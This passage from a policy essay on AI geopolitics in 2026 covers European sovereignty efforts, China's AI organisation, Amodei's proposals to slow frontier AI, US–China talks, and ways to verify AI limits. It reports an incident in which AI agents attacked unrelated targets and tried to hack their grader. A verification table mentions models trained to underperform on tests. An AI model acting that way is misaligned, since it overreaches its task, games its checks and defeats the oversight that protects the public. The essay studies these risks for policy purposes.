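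The proposal would change fairly little. The Commission estimates that it would exclude non-European companies from between 1 and 10 percent of government cloud contracts. Meyers compares a recent €180 million purchase of "sovereign" cloud services with at least €10.8 billion in agreements between member states and the large American companies. During that purchase, the Commission found that no European firm could avoid foreign-controlled hardware altogether, so it has relaxed the requirement. The package also contains little new money for AI or chips.

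Meyers thinks Europe has not yet decided whether it wants to be richer or safer. A bank that must buy an inferior European model becomes less competitive, while one that uses the best American model can lose access to it overnight. He suggests that Europe focus less on copying American services and more on making products that nobody else can do without, as ASML does. The United States would then depend on Europe too, and an unfriendly American president would have to consider how Europeans might respond. This is good advice, but following it would take years, and a government needs some protection in the meantime.

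Brussels sees its two policies as compatible. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a contribution to Europe's own technological sovereignty. That is reasonable for minerals, where China is the dominant supplier, but membership does not reduce Europe's dependence on American AI models.

### India after the AI Impact Summit

India is trying to be a customer, a partner and an independent developer at once. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where more than 80 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". India joined Pax Silica the same week.

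Membership was a change for India, which avoids alliances, though members have to do little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Indians had differing ideas of what they had joined. Much of the Indian press considered it a semiconductor agreement, and others considered it a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints, while the State Department had always described it as mainly about AI. India signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, which suggests that it was content with the terms, even though the June order had applied to Indians as much as to anyone else.

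India has so many users and engineers that American companies have a strong commercial reason to keep serving it. This makes a deliberate cut-off unlikely, but Indian developers would still have to wait for American chips.

### Carney's call and jointly built models

At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued that middle powers must act together, "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He said that a country that negotiates alone with a much stronger one accepts what it is offered and only pretends to be sovereign. On AI, he wanted democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies).

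The June cut-off gave his argument a concrete example. Reiners reports that the EU and Canada have since sought to band together to gain bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. At the G7 summit in June, the US and its allies discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to frontier models, but in October Reiners judged that American controls on such models had only tightened since then.

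Some Europeans want to go further and build a frontier model together. They often cite as a model CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly because none could afford its machines alone. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a "CERN for AI" would cost roughly €30–35 billion over its first three years. Smaller public projects already exist. Swiss universities, for example, released a fully open model, Apertus, in September 2025, but it was well behind the frontier.

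CERN is an imperfect precedent because its members do not compete to sell particle physics. Countries sharing an AI laboratory would disagree over where to put it, whose companies could use its best model first, and whether armies could use the model at all. Meyers notes that large EU countries with sovereign cloud schemes have favoured their own suppliers instead of building one European champion. The coalition would also have to stay together when Washington offered one of its members a better deal.

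### Could any of them become a third AI pole?

The largest programmes are small beside those of the United States and China.

| Country | Public programme | Planned or available chips |
|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | €20 billion fund for up to five AI "gigafactories" | About 100,000 in each |
| **South Korea** | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in 2026 | More than 260,000 from Nvidia, for government and companies |
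| **India** | About 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years | About 38,000 |
| **Canada** | C$2 billion ($1.4 billion) for computing | No comparable total |

Europe's €20 billion is less than half of what Alibaba alone plans to spend over three years. If all five gigafactories open and each chip is 2.5 times as powerful as Nvidia's H100, they will have the computing power of 1.25 million H100s. That is about 6 percent of the world total, which ChinaTalk estimates at 20 million, and less than half of what Chinese companies can use. If the gigafactories took two years to open and world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, their share would be well under 1 percent. Newer chips would raise that figure, but Europe would need far more of them to keep a 6 percent share.

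Adding South Korea and India would bring the total to about 2 million H100 equivalents on the same assumption, only about 70 percent of China's present supply. Nearly all these chips would come from Nvidia. A coalition that needed US export licences every time it expanded could train a good model, but it would not be an independent AI power. China's chips are worse and scarcer, but China makes about a third of its computing power itself.

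None of these plans is therefore likely to create a third AI pole within the next few years. A coalition of middle powers could still give Washington a reason not to mistreat its members. If chip suppliers such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea agreed with their neighbours to respond jointly when any member was cut off, Washington would have to consider that response before issuing another order like June's. The members would need a credible agreement to share the resulting losses, because the country that controls the critical supply would otherwise bear most of them.

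### Beijing's rival offer

China presents itself as the alternative for countries that do not want to depend on the United States. In July 2025, three days after the United States released its AI plan, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference where Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new international organisation. The Chinese plan calls for shared infrastructure, open-source technology, help for poorer countries and a central role for the United Nations.

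A year later, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The organisation is outside the UN system, although the plan supported the UN. Its agreed principles include respect for the UN Charter and "extensive consultation", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. Members will learn more about their influence from who can vote on which decisions than from these principles.

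The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). The organisation's 29 members make up about 15 percent of the UN's membership, so it is no closer than Pax Silica to including every nation.

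The practical benefits are small so far, too. The 5,000 training places that China has pledged, spread over five years and about 130 developing countries, come to roughly eight per country a year. Open-weight models are much more valuable, since a ministry in Addis Ababa could adapt one to Amharic without fear of losing access to it. Reiners thinks even Europeans may find them irresistible.

Open weights widen choice, but the user still needs chips. A country could run a Chinese model on American chips in its own data centre, and then neither power could switch it off. China could stop providing updates and the United States could refuse to replace worn-out chips, but either step would take months or years to have much effect. If the country instead bought a complete Chinese system, with Huawei chips, Chinese engineers and a cloud service run from China, it would lose this protection and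 depend on Beijing much as a subscriber to Claude depends on Washington. Chinese developers also decide how their models discuss subjects such as Taiwan.

American policy makes Beijing's offer more attractive. Brazil and Indonesia, founding members of the Shanghai organisation, are among the five countries that need American licences for advanced chips under the November rule. They signed four months before the rule took effect, so they may have joined for other reasons, but the rule gives them another reason to keep a Chinese supplier available.

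### Does access matter more than ownership?

Aditya Vashistha, who leads Cornell University's Global AI Initiative, argued in *Time* that most of the world is a bystander in the AI race. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) objects that other countries have little say in how AI "is built, tested, and governed".

The evidence supports this for building AI, since the United States and China hold most of the world's computing power and nearly all the best models. Testing is a partial exception because of Britain's institute, though its work on Fable gave Britain no say over the June order. In governance, other countries can join the groups that Washington and Beijing have set up. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a separate American-led statement under Pax Silica, committing them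 to favour growth over strict regulation of AI. These countries chose to sign, but it is hard to know how many helped write the statement.

In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg argues that countries should stop trying to own everything. He imagines forty governments each building a national model in a market too small to support it, and all of them reproducing last year's breakthrough. He wants each country to contribute what it does best, whether minerals, talent or capital, and to use its partners' best technology. When the United States had no major maker of 5G network equipment, it bought from allies and put its effort into software and AI.

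Kilcoyne (2026) makes a similar case about Europe in *The Sane Insanity of Digital Sovereignty*. He thinks Europe cannot reproduce frontier AI through industrial policy and that mutual dependence would protect it better. ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* warns that the EU's cloud proposal could deprive governments of the best American AI in the areas where quality matters most.

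They are right about growth, because a country gains far more from using an excellent foreign model in its factories and hospitals than from owning a mediocre one, and most countries have never owned the technologies that made them richer. But the 5G example also supports the other side, because the United States could rely on Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden only when neither country could plausibly threaten it, and it kept Huawei out because it feared dependence on a rival. Helberg predicts that American firms will "stand alone at the frontier" and keep its profits, which makes the partnership sound less equal.

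A country without its own frontier model can still protect itself against losing access to the best American ones. It can fall back on an open-weight model that is perhaps three to ten months behind, provided it already has chips and people who know how to run it. It would lose some quality and a good deal of convenience, but most services could continue. Preparing this fallback is much cheaper than training a rival to Claude. For now the best fallback models are Chinese, which gives Washington its own reason to support good American open models.

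The United States could also make access more reliable, and Reiners recommends that it guarantee its technology to Europeans. A serious guarantee might include a minimum supply of chips, several months' notice before any cut-off, and an independent panel to hear appeals, with a narrow exception for emergencies. A government that wanted market share would have good reason to offer this, because customers would stop looking for other suppliers. But the guarantee would mean giving up the threat of a cut-off, so it would not suit a government that wanted to keep the power to coerce its allies.

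## Can the United States keep its lead and still agree limits with China?

The United States could guarantee its allies access to American AI without slowing its own laboratories. A serious agreement with China would restrict the United States more, because Beijing would expect the limits to apply to both countries. As recently as January 2026, Dario Amodei thought slowing down was almost impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. He changed his mind in September, and two weeks later Washington and Beijing announced a formal dialogue on AI.

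### Amodei's plan to "pace" the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The other was an incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet.

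Amodei would let companies keep training models, but he wants them to spend enough time on safety and outsiders to confirm that they have. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to deceive people or attack computers. Studying them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

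Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic has already committed to this. Companies in democracies would also agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law obstructs such agreements. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

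Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling, distillation and the renting of data centres abroad. He predicted that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". They are part of the slowdown because, as Bauschard explains, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. The plan makes sense for the United States but gives China little reason to take part, since China would enter the talks weaker and still not get the chips.

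### What changed in November

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, is mostly about American law. He wants the government to be able to block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release, and he wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

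A legal requirement would address one of the best criticisms of the September plan. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November proposals would give the evaluators similar backing if Congress passed and Trump signed them.

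The waiting period could use up much of the American lead. A company that builds two frontier models a year and loses the full 60 to 90 days each time would fall another four to six months behind its old schedule every year. Chinese models are now only three to ten months behind, so if China did not slow down, it could catch up in six months to two and a half years. In practice, the company would lose less time, because its researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

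Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and supports the three chip bills that Amodei endorses, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Part 2 still describes the international step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei has become much more specific about what American companies should do, but has not changed his chip policy towards China.

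### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors who agree to hold back a product for safety can still look like a cartel. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a Carnegie Endowment discussion (Leicht and Singer, 2026), mentions the argument that Trump could use antitrust law to stop AI companies from coordinating. It adds that if one major developer refused to join, the risk would be almost as high as before.

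The first legal challenge came from chatbot subscribers, who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

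A law that imposed the same wait on every company would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a private bargain. It would also help with China, since a promise from Anthropic and OpenAI would mean little to Beijing if Google or a new company could ignore it.

### "Fearmongering", or a gift to China?

China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", Leicht and Singer report. The commerce ministry's reaction is less certain. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes the ministry as calling Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan's source is *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. According to that report, the ministry was responding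 to American accusations of distillation, some days before the essay appeared, so it may not have been answering Amodei.

A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by saying a worldwide slowdown needs China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. The two aims are not strictly contradictory, since countries often pressure a rival while bargaining with it. But the chip controls make it hard for Beijing to tell whether Amodei wants a slowdown for safety or to keep China in second place.

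Chinese engineers have their own reasons for distrust. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read blog post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap, and that Anthropic could not be trusted to provide it. Liu expects AI to match his specialist work within a year, but he keeps going because other companies would carry on without him. He writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Amodei had made much the same argument in January.

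Some American critics attacked the plan as too soft on China. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. Others thought it too harsh. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused Amodei of agitating for "an AI Cold War". Each objection fits half of the plan, because a slowdown without chip controls would help China catch up, while chip controls alone would simply be containment.

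Gina Raimondo, who was commerce secretary when the United States introduced its chip controls in 2022, also argues in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026) that America should outcompete China on the technology while working with it on the risks. The Toda Peace Institute thinks the talks should include many more countries. It proposes a process in the United Nations General Assembly on how to verify limits on frontier AI, and a body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Other countries would have more reason to accept rules made this way. For now, though, the United States and China have nearly all the best models, so an agreement between the two would cover most of the danger with far fewer negotiators.

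### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This is the firmest result so far, because both governments published it, the United States in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China in a State Council text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "SI", for "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Even on a small point like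 this, the White House's account needs checking against Beijing's.

In November the two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

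| Reported result | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Dialogue on risks and benefits** | Published by both governments |
| **Channel for AI incidents** | Published by both governments |
| **Shared use of the term "super intelligence"** | White House only; the Chinese text says "AI" |
| **Need for "joint guardrails"** | Trump's remarks, without details |
| **AI "always under human control"** | China's account of the talks |
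| **Humans involved in military decisions** | Bessent's remarks; in no written statement |

Neither of the published agreements limits what the two countries may build, but they could still be useful. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. The precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union at the time, so rivals do not need to be equal to agree on ways of avoiding accidents.

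### Does a lead bring China to the table?

Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best while America has a large advantage. A country that is far behind has less hope of winning the race, so it should be more willing to settle. The opposing view is that states accept limits on their weapons only when they are roughly equal, since the weaker side will not agree to stay weaker. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, take a position in between. They think China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, but that Washington can get a deal that binds both countries by threatening "throttling" of China's AI.

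The main precedent for negotiating from a monopoly is discouraging. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activities, from mines to reactors. The authority would have inspectors, and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to surrender its veto. It was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

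The Baruch Plan is evidence that a lead does not persuade a rival to accept limits if the rival expects to catch up soon. China has even more reason to expect that than the Soviet Union had, since it is months rather than years behind. Under Amodei's plan, as under Baruch's, the other side would accept the rules while America kept its advantage. But the American nuclear monopoly was probably not the only reason Baruch's plan failed. Stalin was unwilling to let foreign inspectors roam the Soviet Union, and he might have refused them even if both countries had had the bomb.

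The two superpowers did agree on limits once they were closer to equal. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had about as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States. In 1972 the two countries limited missile defences and froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years. The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers, about 1,600 on land to America's 1,054. The United States accepted this partly because it led in bombers and in missiles with several warheads, which the freeze did not limit.

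SALT suggests that two countries can agree limits if they are roughly equal overall, even when each leads in something. America leads China in chips and China leads America in electricity, so a similar bargain is conceivable. But a limit can also redirect a race. After SALT limited the number of missile launchers, both sides put more warheads on each missile, and their arsenals grew. If an AI agreement limited the size of data centres, companies would put more effort into getting better models from the same chips.

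The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better precedent for Anthropic's view. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan accepted the lower limit partly because America could easily have outbuilt it. In return, the Americans scrapped much of their building programme. They and the British also promised not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made Japan safer at home. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

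A strong lead can therefore produce an agreement, at least for a decade or so, if the leader gives up something valuable. The United States could offer China a fixed schedule for buying older chips, or a cap on its own largest training runs. Goldstein and Salib's approach allows such a trade, but Amodei's insistence on restricting chip sales does not, even though chips are what Chinese laboratories most want from America.

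Each side's willingness to negotiate also depends on where it thinks the race is going. A country that expects to pull ahead or catch up would rather negotiate later, so the best time for an agreement is when neither side expects to gain much by waiting. At present, Amodei predicts a wider American lead, while many Chinese developers can see that they have stayed within months of the frontier despite the controls. If the November export rule cuts off most of China's rented chips in 2027, Beijing may become more willing to talk, but Washington would have less reason to offer anything.

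An accident could change both sides' thinking more than a shift in the lead would. In a Carnegie discussion, Singer suggests that China's refusal reflects the state of its relations with America, and that Beijing may reconsider once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Each government would have to fear its own AI at least as much as the other country's, but the two countries would not have to be equally advanced.

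### What inspectors would have to check

The 1972 agreements relied on satellites that could photograph missile silos. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and neither had to admit inspectors. AI is harder to count. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

| What an agreement might limit | How to check it | How a country might cheat |
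|---|---|---|
| **Number of chips** | Factory and customs records, then inspections | Smuggle chips or make them secretly |
| **Location of chips** | Timed replies from each chip | Disable or imitate the reply |
| **Large data centres** | Satellite images and electricity use | Spread the work over smaller sites |
| **Training runs** | Records kept by the chips, checked by inspectors | Use unregistered chips |
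| **Abilities of models** | Tests with access to the model | Hide the best model, or train it to do badly on tests |
| **AI-run research** | Evaluators inside the laboratory | Call it ordinary programming |

Chips are the best place to start because only a few companies can make advanced ones. Inspectors could also check a chip's approximate location by sending it a coded message from their computer and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. This is precise enough to detect a move from Malaysia to Beijing, but not one between two buildings in Shanghai.

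Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, and inspectors would compare it with fingerprints from a random sample of chips. The sample could be small. If a country secretly used 1 percent of its registered chips for a forbidden run, checking 300 chips at random would catch it about 95 percent of the time.

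The calculation fails if the country uses chips that are not on the register. Beijing would first have to declare its smuggled chips, which supply roughly a sixth of the computing power Chinese companies can use. It might do so only in return for an amnesty. Huawei's factories would also need monitoring. Washington would face the same demands, and American companies would worry that Chinese inspectors had come to steal their methods.

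Amodei's latest proposals would make an international agreement harder to check. In September he considered capping the computing power that companies use to improve their models. He now prefers to hold back any model that reaches a dangerous level of ability without matching safeguards, as Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) explains. This is better policy inside the United States because it rewards companies for making models safer. But inspectors can estimate computing power from chips and electricity bills, whereas they have to test a model to know what it can do. Neither government would readily let a rival test its best models.

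A waiting period before new models help build their successors might be the limit that suits both countries best. If both waited equally long, the American lead in months would stay about the same. The United States would mainly lose the chance that rapid self-improvement would turn its lead into supremacy, and China would gain protection against that. But this limit is also among the hardest to verify, because AI-run research uses the same chips as ordinary work. Each country would need to let evaluators whom the other trusts into its leading laboratories, and Trump and Xi have announced nothing close to that.
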